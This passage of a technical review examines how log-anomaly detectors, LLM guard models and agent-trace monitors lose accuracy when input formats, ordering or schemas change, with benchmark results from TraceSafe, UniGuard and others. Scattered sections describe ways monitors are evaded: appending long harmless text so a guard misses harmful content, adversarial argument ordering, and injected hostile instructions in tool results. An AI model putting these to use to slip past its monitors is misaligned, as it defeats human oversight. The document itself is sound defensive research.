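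| Detector | F1 on Spark 2 | F1 on Spark 3 | Precision on Spark 3 | Recall on Spark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLog | 0.905 | 0.032 | 0.017 | 0.947 |
| LogAnomaly | 0.935 | 0.038 | 0.020 | 0.923 |
| EvLog | 0.972 | 0.795 | 0.922 | 0.700 |

After the upgrade, DeepLog raised about 58 false alarms for each correct one. LogAnomaly represents templates by meaning but did no better, so that approach isn't enough on its own. On Hadoop, where only 3% of the lines were new, DeepLog's F1 fell from 0.947 to 0.556 and EvLog's from 0.963 to 0.847.

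EvLog is the more usable detector, but it missed 30% of the faulty lines on Spark 3, while DeepLog missed about 5%. The alarm threshold may explain some of EvLog's misses. Huo, Lee and colleagues set it at 0.4 times the largest distance in the training data for tests within one version, and at 0.6 times for tests across versions. A higher threshold produces fewer alarms, both true and false, and a team could make this adjustment only if it knew that the version had changed. EvLog's F1 also dropped to 0.42 when the researchers artificially altered 30% of the lines.

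### Adding a language model

Hadadi, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM meets ML*, kept the parser and added a language model. Their detector, FlexLog, averages the verdicts of small models, such as a decision tree and a simple neural network, with that of a fine-tuned Mistral model with 22 billion parameters. They tested it on the Hadoop and Spark logs from the EvLog study, but scored whole sequences instead of single lines and removed every test sequence that also occurred in training. Their scores are therefore not comparable with EvLog's, which they did not include. They did test many other detectors under the same conditions:

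| Detector | Uses a parser | Trains on labelled faults | F1, Hadoop 2 to 3 | F1, Spark 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexLog | Yes | Yes | 0.982 | 0.892 |
| Convolutional network | Yes | Yes | 0.980 | 0.840 |
| NeuralLog | No | Yes | 0.948 | 0.834 |
| LightAD (the best of several small models) | Yes | Yes | 0.980 | 0.829 |
| LogRobust | Yes | Yes | 0.927 | 0.757 |
| LogAnomaly | Yes | No | 0.310 | 0.216 |
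| DeepLog | Yes | No | 0.367 | 0.122 |

Working without a parser did not clearly help NeuralLog here. Labelled examples of faults seem to have mattered much more. A detector trained only on normal runs treats anything unfamiliar as suspicious, and much of the log is unfamiliar after an upgrade. Training on faults as well lets a detector look for signs of those faults, but someone has to label them first.

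The same study shows that tests on synthetic edits can overstate how well a detector handles real log changes. LogRobust scored 0.938 when 30% of the Spark templates were synthetically altered, but 0.757 on the real upgrade. One of the synthetic edits only inserted the word "so" into a very long message.

FlexLog needs fewer labels than its competitors, and trained on about a third of the distinct sequences in the Hadoop and Spark logs. But it is slow, taking up to 6 hours and 35 minutes to train, compared with 26 minutes for the slowest alternative, and 0.77 to 0.99 seconds to classify each sequence. In Le and Zhang's tests, on different hardware, NeuralLog took 3.1 milliseconds and LogRobust 0.2. FlexLog's speed is tolerable for reviewing stored logs, but a service that produces millions of sequences a day would need a lot of computing power to run it.

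FlexLog also has a default that would be risky in a security monitor. If the language model's answer contains no valid label, FlexLog queries the model up to five more times and then marks the sequence "normal" to avoid a false alarm. Claude Code instead blocks the action when it can't read its monitor's verdict.

### Where the field stands in 2026

According to *LogCDM* (2026), detectors still parse log lines into templates because the wording changes between versions, and parsing errors limit how well the next model can perform. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of language models in log analysis, describes how an accurate set of templates becomes outdated as code, dependencies and logging settings change. Many security teams also still rely on hand-written rules because, according to *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (2026), they are easy to understand and to adjust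 a little at a time.

Detectors can lose accuracy even when the wording of log messages stays fixed. *CAShift* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested attack detectors on records of system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. These calls have standard names, so there is little wording to change. The tests varied the application, its version, or the software that runs its containers, and the detectors' F1 scores fell by 17% on average. Swapping the container software, a routine infrastructure change, altered the logs far more than an attack did. It shifted the frequency of some calls by more than 30%, whereas the largest gap between attacks and normal activity was 4.67%. Retraining on selected new logs raised F1 by up to 27%.

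### Applying this to agent logs

These detectors look for departures from normal patterns, while a monitor of agent logs has to judge whether an action is harmful, which is often a different question. Reading a file and then sending an email is a very common sequence, even when the file is customers.csv and the recipient is outside the firm. An agent's first use of a new tool is rare, even when the tool is harmless. An F1 of 0.89 on Spark faults therefore can't be used to estimate how well any method would catch harmful tool calls.

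Templates also discard the values needed to judge harm. The email becomes something like "send_email to * attachment *", whether it goes to a colleague or a stranger. *NLLog* (2026), which describes a detector for security teams, lists the loss of unusual network addresses and identifiers among its limitations, along with templates that an attacker might inject.

Agent logs need less parsing because tool calls already have named fields, but ordinary logs can also contain structured data. At the cloud provider where Vervaet worked, almost 60% of the words and symbols in internal log messages came from JSON or XML attached to the text, and Vervaet recommends extracting that part before parsing the rest. The synthetic tests of LogRobust, EvLog and FlexLog changed words within messages, or removed, repeated and shuffled whole messages. They did not rename a JSON field, move it a level deeper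 or turn an object into a string, so their scores don't measure how well detectors handle those changes.

The distinguishability condition still applies, because it concerns the step before the monitor and covers any adapter. An adapter that can't find the recipient in the nested email record violates it, because an email to a colleague and one to lee@outside.example then look identical if the two records are otherwise the same.

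## Language models given the same content in different formats

A language model that monitors an agent can receive every field of a record intact and still change its verdict because the layout is new. Researchers have measured this sensitivity since 2023, using short classification tasks, uploaded documents, tables and chat responses. None of these experiments used agent logs, so their error rates don't apply to agent monitors, but the experiments help show which layout changes are risky and how much of the problem comes from the model itself.

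### Colons, spaces and capital letters

A prompt for a classification task often contains an instruction, a few solved examples and the new case, all under the same labels, such as "Passage:" and "Answer:". Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, tested how much accuracy depends on the formatting of those labels. They wrote a small grammar that generates alternative layouts by changing the separator after a label, the spacing between fields, the capitalization and the list numbering style. The words and order of the labels stay the same, so all the layouts have the same meaning.

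The team drew 10 layouts at random for each of 53 tasks and calculated the spread, which is the accuracy under the best layout minus the accuracy under the worst:

spread = maxᵢ m(pᵢ, D) − minᵢ m(pᵢ, D)

Here pᵢ is a layout, D is the set of test cases and m is accuracy. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the spread reached 76 points with LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. Some of the changes that produced large differences are tiny:

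| Change, each on a different task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| A space replaces the colon after "passage" and "answer" | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| The space after a double colon disappears | 41.8% | 61.6% |
| "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" become lower case | 61.4% | 71.4% |

Sclar and colleagues picked these examples because the differences are large, and most small changes had much smaller effects. The task in the first row has four possible answers, so random guessing would score 25%, and the colons must have pushed the model towards wrong answers.

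A layout that suits one model may not suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least two points on a task, changing the layout made the winner lose by at least two points 14% of the time. A team therefore can't choose a layout for its monitor from another model's results, and should check the layout again whenever it replaces the model.

Improving a layout step by step doesn't work well either. When Sclar and colleagues made two small changes in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, as expected by chance.

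These models are now old, and they learned each task from one or five examples in the prompt. Larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions did not remove the problem. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points across 320 layouts, with a maximum of 56. For an agent monitor, the closest equivalent would be an adapter whose template changes from "Tool: send_email" to "TOOL - send_email". The grammar never renamed, moved or nested fields.

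### One document as text, Markdown, JSON and CSV

Larger format changes occur when people upload files to a commercial AI service. The provider's software extracts the contents and prepares them for the model, much as an adapter does for a monitor. In *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that built LogRobust, tested four such workflows: OpenAI's with GPT-4o, Anthropic's with Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Alibaba's with Qwen-Long.

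The team took 250 cases from each of four tasks. MedQA has questions from US medical licensing exams, Construct has records that mix health and demographic fields, and DiscrimEval asks for decisions about people and is designed to reveal discrimination. The fourth task is to predict which clients of a Taiwanese bank will default on their credit cards. The team wrote each case as plain text, Markdown, JSON and CSV, and ran each file three times through each workflow, for a total of 48,000 runs. Two experts checked 20 sets of files and found that the meaning was the same in all four formats.

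Zhang and colleagues used metamorphic tests, which change an input in a way that shouldn't matter and check that the output stays the same. This method doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. They tested for three kinds of invariance:

- **Decision.** For any two formats, the workflow should reach the same decision.
- **Evidence.** The model lists up to ten facts from the file that support its decision, and software sorts these into categories such as age or symptom. The number of categories that two lists share, divided by the number that appear in either, should be at least 0.3.
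- **Stability.** If three runs agree with each other in one format, they should also agree in the others.

The evidence test is lenient. If one list covers age and symptom, and another covers symptom and job, they share one category out of three and pass with a score of 0.33. The stability test doesn't penalise a case that is unstable in every format, because its instability doesn't differ between formats.

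Violations were common, though the rates varied widely by task:

| Task | Decision changed | Evidence changed | Stability changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 50.42% | 16.43% | 51.94% |
| Construct | 38.17% | 20.03% | 54.80% |
| DiscrimEval | 14.97% | 35.52% | 17.10% |
| Credit card default | 61.77% | 28.60% | 57.50% |
| Average | 41.33% | 25.14% | 45.33% |

The average of 41.33% for decisions counts a case as a violation if the decision differs between any two of the four formats, so it is not a flip rate between two particular formats. Some of those differences would also have appeared between two runs on the same file.

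In one credit card case, a 50-year-old married man had an inactive account and a single late payment in six months. Google's workflow predicted a default with 80% confidence when the record was in Markdown, citing the late payment and the balance. When the same record was in JSON, it predicted no default with 95% confidence, citing the man's age, sex and marital status.

In 36.44% of the cases where the evidence changed, the decision stayed the same. These cases matter to a reviewer who relies on a monitor's explanation, although the listed facts are only the model's own account of its reasons.

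### How much of this applies to JSON logs

The study's worst results were for CSV. The next table compares JSON and CSV with plain text. Each cell shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, followed by the share of answers that changed.

| Workflow | MedQA, JSON | MedQA, CSV | Construct, JSON | Construct, CSV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | +0.3 / 3.3% | −52.3 / 65.7% | −7.9 / 9.2% | −28.8 / 29.8% |
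| Anthropic | +1.5 / 10.7% | −25.2 / 74.3% | +6.9 / 14.4% | −11.6 / 22.9% |
| Google | −0.1 / 6.7% | −1.2 / 14.2% | −5.0 / 13.5% | −3.8 / 13.9% |
| Alibaba | −16.6 / 33.2% | +1.6 / 20.1% | −1.2 / 1.2% | −56.0 / 56.0% |

Zhang and colleagues give the largest drop in accuracy as 53.63 points in their abstract but 56.00 in the main text. The detailed results support 56.00, which is Alibaba's drop on Construct with CSV, and don't include 53.63.

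Agent logs are usually JSON, and seven of the eight changes in accuracy with JSON were smaller than 8 percentage points. More answers changed than these differences show, because new errors and new correct answers partly cancelled out. With Anthropic's workflow on MedQA, accuracy was 55.43% for Markdown and 57.16% for JSON, but the answers differed on 16.14% of the questions.

It is unclear whether the models or the providers' software caused most of the failures. In OpenAI's workflow, code in a sandbox opens the file and extracts the contents. Anthropic's and Google's software parses the file, cuts it into pieces and inserts them into the model's input. Zhang and colleagues tested each workflow as a whole and left separating these stages to future work.

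The results suggest that the software matters a great deal. Google's workflow lost less than 4 points on either task with CSV, while Alibaba's improved slightly on one task and did much worse on the other. If models simply found CSV hard to read, all four workflows should have struggled with it. OpenAI's workflow gave the same answer three times for more than 95% of Construct cases in plain text, Markdown or JSON, but for only 14% in CSV, even though the team had set the temperature, which controls randomness in the model's output, to zero. The model may have written slightly different code each time to open the CSV file, which could explain the instability, but nobody has checked. The four models also differ from each other, so the comparison can't establish that the software caused the different results.

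The cause of a monitor's error determines who has to fix it. A better model won't help much if the adapter garbles a nested record, but the team may need a different layout or a different model if the model misreads text that the adapter prepared correctly.

### Voting and format routing

Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies on MedQA and Construct. With voting, the workflow processes the same file three times and takes the majority decision. With format routing, software first converts every file to the format that worked best for that workflow and task in earlier tests.

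Voting reduced decision violations by only 7.08 percentage points on average, and it made Alibaba's workflow slightly worse on both tasks. This makes sense, because if a format leads the model to the same wrong answer most of the time, the majority vote will be wrong too.

Routing reduced decision violations by 44.21 points, from about 44.3% to 0.1%. This follows almost automatically from the method, because the software converts all four files to one format. The workflow then receives the same file four times, so its decisions should rarely differ. Voting also removed every stability violation, because it combines three runs into one verdict and leaves nothing to compare.

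The accuracy figures are better evidence for routing. On Construct, OpenAI's workflow answered 69.93% of cases correctly from CSV files and 98.67% after the files were converted to Markdown. The CSV files therefore contained the information the workflow needed, and converting them helped the workflow use it.

An adapter can do the same for agent logs by rewriting every record in one standard layout before the monitor reads it. The email with nested recipients would then reach the model in the same form as the old one. This only works if the adapter can parse each incoming version, so a format change may break the adapter instead of confusing the model, but ordinary software tests can find errors more easily in the adapter. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the best format may change when a provider updates its workflow or model.

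### Order of items

The order of content in agent logs can also change. Several studies have tested how language models respond when items in a list, such as passages or answer options, are reordered. Reordering list items is different from reordering the keys within a JSON object.

In *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini the same items in original and shuffled order. Shuffling mostly had small effects. When GPT-4o chose the better of two answers to a question, its F1 fell from 0.53 to 0.50, and when it chose the most relevant of several passages, its F1 fell from 0.49 to 0.45. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, its F1 stayed at 0.83. GPT-4o mini usually lost more, and both models tended to do worse when the inputs were longer.

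Much longer lists produce much larger effects. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested 15 recent models on lists of 2,000 short items, such as movie reviews. The models had to say which of two labels was more common. One label applied to 1,100 items and the other to 900. The items were easy, since two models had already classified every one correctly when it was shown alone. The researchers arranged each list in seven orders, for instance with all the majority items at the beginning, in the middle or at the end.

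For every model, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst orders was at least 40 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest gap, and Gemma 4 26B and Llama 4 Maverick had gaps of about 90 points. Models generally did best when the majority items came first. Each model had only about 30 runs for most orders, and picking the best and worst of seven orders exaggerates the gap somewhat. But chance is unlikely to explain differences this large. The same pattern appeared with as few as 100 items.

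The models may answer wrongly because they don't work through the whole list. Chen and colleagues read 222 reasoning traces that ended in wrong answers. In 72% of them, the model mainly discussed consecutive items from the start of the list and typically stopped within the first 200 items. Prompts that told the model to consider every item, or to count in groups and add up the totals, did not help consistently.

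A safety monitor usually has to find one harmful action among many harmless ones, and rarely has to count a majority. But if a model skims a long trace in the same way, it may miss an email at event 1,500 in any format. An adapter that switches from oldest-first to newest-first would then change which events the model reads closely.

Model designers can remove sensitivity to order for short lists of options. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) covers designs that give the same answer in any order, except when rounding errors decide between nearly tied options. In tests of one such model, the answer changed for at most 0.06% of the pairs of orders. Order sensitivity is harder to remove for a trace, because the order of its events carries information.

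### Order of keys, names and nesting

No published experiment seems to have changed only the order or only the nesting of JSON keys. The closest evidence comes from tables, where a column is roughly equivalent to a JSON field.

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Order*, rearranged the rows and columns of tables and asked models questions whose answers don't depend on the arrangement. In their notation, a table T becomes

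P_r T P_c

where P_r reorders the rows below the header and P_c reorders the columns. Random reordering was sometimes enough to make a model's answer wrong. The team then searched for the worst arrangement. A table with eight rows and eight columns has 8! × 8!, or about 1.6 billion, arrangements, which is too many to try one by one. Their method therefore treats the arrangement as a set of continuous numbers, adjusts these to make the correct answer less likely, and then converts the result to the nearest real arrangement. This did more damage than random shuffling, and the bad arrangements also worked against other models.

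A routine schema change is more like a random shuffle than a deliberate search. An attacker might have more control, because an agent's model writes the arguments of its own tool calls and could put them in any order. Testing every order is easy for a small call such as send_email, whose three arguments have only six possible orders.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrustDABench*, came closer to a real schema migration. They gave models a question and some spreadsheets or CSV files, along with tools for running code, then changed the files in ways that should leave the answer the same. Many of these changes have a counterpart in agent logs:

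| Change to a table | Counterpart in an agent log |
|---|---|
| Shuffling the columns | Reordering fields |
| Replacing a header with a synonym | Renaming "to" as "recipient" |
| Splitting one table into several linked ones | Splitting a message and its tool calls into separate records |
| Rearranging headers that have several levels | Moving a field deeper |
| Adding a similar-looking column | Adding a new field such as "reply_to" |

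Claude-Sonnet-5 was the most consistent of the eight models, failing an average of 9.10% of the changed tasks after solving the originals. Some of these failures may be ordinary variation, since a model that solved a task once might have failed it on a second try with the original file. The average also includes files with added misleading data, which changes the content as well as the layout. Models had the most trouble when they had to combine several tables or work out which rows were real observations. If the same is true of agent logs, splitting a record in two is riskier than reordering its fields.

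*How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) reports an experiment that did use JSON from tools, in which simplifying the JSON improved the performance of every model compared. The researchers kept only the parts of each response needed by code already written to find the right answer. This removed irrelevant content along with nesting, so the improvement can't be attributed to structure alone. A monitor's adapter also has no such code for selecting what to keep.

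### Safety judges and changes of style

The tasks so far involve finding or counting facts, whereas a monitor has to decide whether something is harmful. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four open guard models, which are models that label text as safe or unsafe. They used 100 chat responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as bullet points, as a news report and as a story. People then labelled the new versions without access to the old labels, and the two sets of labels agreed almost perfectly. The table shows each guard model's recall:

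| Guard model | Original | Bullet points | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 88% | 86% | 76% | 64% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 52% | 48% | 30% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 8B | 96% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| WildGuard | 98% | 98% | 98% | 88% |

The story version raised the miss rate for harmful responses by 24 percentage points for HarmBench's classifier and by 20 for ShieldGemma. WildGuard's miss rate rose from 2% to 12%, which is five more misses among only 50 harmful responses. Eiras and colleagues give this increase as 12 points in their text, but their results show 10. LLaMA Guard did not miss more harmful responses, but its false positive rate rose from 12% to 18%.

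Bullet points improved the accuracy of all four guard models by only one or two responses in 100. The stories had a much clearer effect, but it is less relevant to log formats because retelling a response as a story changes nearly every sentence, while renaming a JSON field leaves the wording of the harmful content unchanged.

Another of their tests, which they designed as an attack, may be closer to what happens in logs. They left each harmful response unchanged and added a long harmless answer after it. WildGuard then missed all 50 harmful responses, while ShieldGemma's recall rose from 50% to 72%. A new schema version can also surround a tool call with a lot of harmless text, such as tool definitions and settings. Nobody seems to have tested how this affects monitors, and these results suggest that it could raise or lower their recall.

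Chinese-language evidence also suggests that guard models rely partly on the form of a text. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven guard models on responses to risky questions, many of which the team had disguised by changing their wording or structure. Recall on the responses to disguised questions ranged from 23% to 64%. Some guard models appeared to judge the type of task instead of the content, for example by treating a harmful statement as safe because it was part of a translation. The disguises changed the responses as well as the questions, so the study doesn't isolate format, but it shows that a guard model can miss harmful content when the task looks routine. Tool calls almost always look routine, and guard models trained on chat text may have further trouble with them.

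### When the request for an answer causes the disagreement

Some of the measured sensitivity may come from errors in how the model expresses its answer or how software extracts that answer for scoring, rather than from how well the model understands its input.

Sclar and colleagues scored answers in two ways. In the first, they took the allowed answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. In the second, the model wrote its answer and software checked whether the text began with the right words. A single small change in layout moved accuracy by at least 5 points in 11% of cases with the first method and 24% with the second. The layouts and models were the same, so the difference came from the scoring method.

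In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked inside five open models to find where such disagreements arise. One model, Gemma-3-12B, rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

The researchers traced which internal components affected a model's answer when it gave a rating and when it chose a label such as yes or no. Both kinds of answer used a shared set of components, followed by separate components for each. They propose that the shared components make the judgment and the later ones turn it into a number or a word, sometimes badly.

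Feldhus and colleagues tested this by recording the activity of the shared components while a model gave a top rating, then inserting it while the same model answered a question that would normally get a negative label. If the shared components carry the judgment, the answer should become positive. In Qwen2.5-7B, it did so at least 99% of the time on four of the five tasks. Results for the other models were uneven. Gemma-3-27B changed its answer in 96.8% of cases when comparing the meaning of sentences, but in only 5.3% when judging the quality of responses. The researchers think the later components cause these failures too, though they accept that the shared activity may itself depend on the format in some cases.

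If that is right, a monitor's underlying judgment may be steadier than the verdicts it gives. A team could then reduce flips by changing how it asks for the verdict, without changing the log format. But field names in the input may affect the judgment as well as the final wording. In one of the paper's checks, renaming the field labels in the prompt noticeably changed which components the models used, whereas rewording the instructions hardly changed them.

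Asking a model to answer in JSON can also make its answers worse. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found that GPT-4o lost 12.2 points on hard mathematics problems when it had to answer in JSON, and the smaller GPT-4o mini lost 28. GPT-4o mini recovered 87% of its loss when it solved the problem first and formatted the answer afterwards. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), which covers 140,000 answers from four models, also found that the effect of the requested answer format differs sharply between models.

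Newer models seem to handle this better, but the evidence concerns the formats they write, not the formats they read. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared six open models with four closed ones. The open models reasoned and wrote substantially worse when they had to answer in a structured format, mostly because of the instruction to use that format. Most of the recent closed models lost little or nothing. For reading, Claude-Sonnet-5's 9.10% failure rate and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 40-point gap are both well above zero, even though these models are much newer than LLaMA-2.

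## Safety classifiers moved from chat text to tool-call traces

Most guard models were trained on chat, using examples that contain a user's request, an assistant's reply, or both. Developers now also run them on agent traces. In tests by several teams in 2026, guard models trained on chat missed most of the harmful traces. These tests ran actual monitors on agent traces, so they are more direct evidence than tests on server logs or medical questions. But traces differ from chats in both layout and the kinds of harm they contain, and it is hard to tell which difference caused the misses.

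### How TraceSafe turns harmless traces into harmful ones

*TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 monitors on traces with one known fault each. To get harmless starting traces, the team ran five models on a public set of tool-calling tasks and kept only the runs in which every call worked.

A program then checked each call in every trace to see which of 12 risks could plausibly occur there. An edit that hides database commands, for example, needs a text argument, not a number. If a risk fitted, the program edited the trace to include it and deleted everything after that call. A language model sometimes supplied a detail, such as a believable wrong name for a tool, but ordinary code inserted, replaced or deleted the JSON keys, so the team knew exactly where each fault was. They kept 90 traces per risk, or 1,080 in total.

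| Group | What the edits do |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Put a hostile instruction in a tool's description, or in a tool's result |
| Privacy | Make the agent pass personal details, an API key or internal data to a tool that has no use for them |
| Hallucination | Remove the unit from a parameter's description, invent a tool name, make up a missing value, add an argument nobody asked for, or remove a parameter's type |
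| Interface | Add an outdated version of a tool, or give a tool a description that contradicts its name |

The interface group comes closest to schema drift. In the typical case, the agent calls an old tool such as v1_pay when the current one is v2_payment. In one unusual published example, the agent calls a tool named "tail", which prints the end of a file, and passes only the file's name. The edit changes the tool's definition, not the call, by marking the optional parameter "lines" as deprecated and adding a new one, "num_lines". GPT-5 mini classified the trace as safe, which Chen and colleagues list as a failure.

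GPT-5 mini seems to have been right, because the agent used neither parameter. If the test's label changes from safe to unsafe when only an unused parameter changes, a monitor gets credit for changing its verdict in a case where its owner would want it to stay the same. A cybersecurity firm helped the team check ten traces per risk, so the full set could contain more labels like this one.

### What "schema" means in the results

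Chen and colleagues report results "without schema" and "with schema", where "schema" means a list of the 12 risks with their definitions. The monitor's instructions include this list only in the second setting. The traces have the same layout in both, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of log format. (Elsewhere in the paper, "schema" refers to the tool definitions.) In two further settings, the monitor had to name the group of risk or the exact risk.

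The next table shows recall followed by the false positive rate for two guard models and four general models:

| Monitor | Safe or unsafe, no definitions | Safe or unsafe, with definitions | Name the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 14% / 2% | 18% / 4% | not tested |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 7% / 1% | 30% / 14% | not tested |
| gpt-oss-120b | 53% / 35% | 70% / 43% | 54% / 59% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92% / 83% | 65% / 50% | 10% / 13% |
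| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% / 61% | 92% / 79% | 73% / 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 88% / 86% | 92% / 90% | 83% / 16% |

The recall figures are averages of the paper's separate results for the 12 risks. They differ from the paper's "Unsafe" column, which for these models can be reproduced only by including the harmless traces in the average. That mistake would raise Llama Guard 3's figure from 14% to 19%.

Chat guard models labeled almost every trace safe, while most general models labeled almost every trace unsafe. GPT-5 mini with no definitions had the highest recall, but it also flagged 83% of the harmless traces. In the two safe-or-unsafe settings, the average of recall and the share of harmless traces passed was between 51% and 63% for all six monitors, compared with 50% for random guessing.

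Changing the instructions cut GPT-5 mini's recall on the same traces from 92% to 65% to 10%. The last figure slightly understates how often it detected a risk, because the monitor also had to name the right group. But when models failed in the most detailed setting, they mostly called the trace harmless and rarely confused one risk with another. Qwen3-14B improved instead, as naming the group turned it from a useless monitor into a fairly good one.

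The results for individual risks are more informative than the averages. With definitions, Granite Guardian's recall on hostile instructions in tool results rose from 9% to 85%, and Llama Guard 3's recall on leaked API keys rose from 35% to 82%. The JSON was no easier to read, so both models must have been able to read it well enough once they had the definitions. In both settings, Llama Guard 3 caught every leak of personal details, a familiar risk in chat, but missed every contradictory tool description, which is a less familiar one.

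Outdated tool versions were among the hardest risks to detect. With definitions, Llama Guard 3 flagged 4% of the traces that had them and Granite Guardian flagged 10%. GPT-5 mini flagged 44% and gpt-oss-120b 28%, but both flagged a larger share of harmless traces, so these results are no evidence that either model detected the outdated version. Problems with labels like the one for "tail" may partly explain the results.

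### Why a correlation of 0.79 does not show that format caused the errors

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models are limited mainly by their skill with structured data. They compared each model's score on TraceSafe with its scores on other tests. The strongest correlation (0.79 in the abstract, 0.80 in the main text) was with a part of RAGTruth, a test in which the model has to find statements in a text that a structured record does not support. The correlation was 0.63 with a coding test and only 0.05 with StrongREJECT, which measures resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model break its rules).

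The study covers only 13 general models and 7 guard models, and some of the comparison scores come from public leaderboards, which may not list the guard models. With 13 models, the standard 95% confidence interval is about 0.42 to 0.93 for a correlation of 0.79, and about −0.52 to 0.59 for a correlation of 0.05. Even these intervals are too narrow, because five of the 13 general models are from the Qwen family and probably share many strengths and weaknesses.

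The 0.79 correlation probably reflects a real relationship, but it could have several causes. RAGTruth and TraceSafe both require a model to compare two things and find a mismatch, such as a call with an argument that the tool's definition doesn't include. A model that is good at such comparisons might do well on both even if every record were in plain English. The near-zero correlation with jailbreak resistance is not very surprising, since refusing a harmful request is a different skill from noticing harm in another agent's work.

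More importantly, the layout never varied, so correlating scores across models can't show that JSON causes errors. That would require giving the same monitors the same traces in JSON and in another format, then comparing the verdicts.

Chen and colleagues also found that accuracy held steady as traces got longer and was higher for traces of 15 or more steps than for traces of five. They suggest that tool definitions make up most of a short trace and distract the monitor from the agent's actions, but they didn't test this.

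### UniGuard and the idea of a view

In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tried to train a guard model that gives the same verdict on a harm wherever it appears. They call the underlying situation a safety case and each form of it a view. For example, leaking customer data is a safety case. Its views include a user's request to send the customer list to a stranger, an assistant's reply that contains the list, and a trace in which the agent attaches customers.csv to an outgoing email.

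In their notation, a view x of the case s is

x = Serialize(s, v)

where v describes the view along six dimensions. These are what the monitor judges (such as a request or an agent's behavior), the type of interaction, who acts, how much context the monitor gets, whether it must apply a written policy, and how the record is written out. Only the last of these is format in the narrow sense.

The team took 1,000 cases from public chat datasets and had a language model write further versions of them. This produced 8,482 training examples, including 3,992 traces of single agents and 1,994 traces of several agents working together. The team instructed the model to make each trace a new safety case rather than a copy of the source chat, with 6 to 12 tools and an assigned type of failure, such as acting without approval. A model trained on these traces could therefore learn about new kinds of risk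 as well as new formats.

### The three training losses

UniGuard starts from Qwen3Guard-0.6B, a small chat guard model, and training adjusts it to reduce the sum of three losses. The first is the usual loss for a classifier:

L_cls = −(1/|B|) Σ log pᵢ(yᵢ)

B is a batch of examples, yᵢ is the correct label of example i, and pᵢ(yᵢ) is the probability the model gives that label. The loss is near zero when this probability is near 1 and large when it is near 0.

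The second is a contrastive loss, which pulls together different views of the same case. The model turns each view into a vector zᵢ of length one, and the product zᵢ·zⱼ measures how similar two views are:

L_ctr = −(1/|I|) Σᵢ (1/|P(i)|) Σₚ log [ exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ·zₐ/τ) ]

P(i) is the set of other views in the batch that share view i's case and label, and p runs over these partners. I is the set of views with at least one partner, and a runs over all the views in the comparison. The loss falls when a view is more similar to its partners than to everything else, so the request to send the customer list and the trace with customers.csv should end up with similar vectors. The constant τ is 0.07, which makes the loss sensitive to small differences. A view that is 0.1 more similar to view i than another counts about four times as much.

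The third loss concerns confidence. Let cᵢ be the probability that the model gives to its own verdict on view i, and rᵢ the average probability it gives to the correct label on the partner views. Then

L_cal = (1/|I|) Σᵢ [ 0.2 · max(0, cᵢ − rᵢ − 0.05)² + 0.1 · max(0, rᵢ − cᵢ − 0.05)² ]

Suppose the model is 95% sure of its verdict on the email trace but gives the correct label a probability of only 60% on the matching request. Subtracting the allowance of 0.05 from the gap of 0.35 leaves 0.30, so the penalty is 0.2 × 0.30² = 0.018. If the two probabilities were swapped, the penalty would be 0.009. Pham and colleagues penalize overconfidence twice as heavily as underconfidence because a person can still review an uncertain verdict. In training, each batch held two views per case, so rᵢ depended on only one other view.

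The total is L = L_cls + 0.3 L_ctr + L_cal.

### Results on ATBench

ATBench is a set of long agent traces. To judge one, a monitor has to consider the available tools, the calls, the results and the agent's final behavior, because the danger may not be visible in the user's request. None of UniGuard's training data came from it. F1 here runs from 0 to 100, and the last column shows calibration error, which measures how far a model's confidence is from its real accuracy:

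| Monitor | Background | F1 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Chat guard model | 7.30 | 38.85 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | Chat guard model | 9.83 | 49.20 |
| PolicyGuard-4B | Trained on agent traces with written policies | 7.05 | 44.98 |
| AgentDoG-4B | Trained to diagnose whole agent traces | 71.10 | 33.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | General model | 66.52 | not available |
| UniGuard-0.6B | Trained on all the views | 66.40 | 7.93 |
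| UniGuard without the contrastive loss | | 42.58 | 10.58 |
| UniGuard without the calibration loss | | 65.99 | 26.44 |
| UniGuard with the classification loss only | | 46.67 | 38.59 |

UniGuard gained 56.57 points over the model it started from. Training on the new examples with the ordinary classification loss produced about 37 of those points, and the contrastive loss produced most of the rest. Larger versions did hardly any better, scoring 67.05 with 4 billion parameters and 66.82 with 8 billion. UniGuard's average F1 on eight chat tests fell by only 0.35 points.

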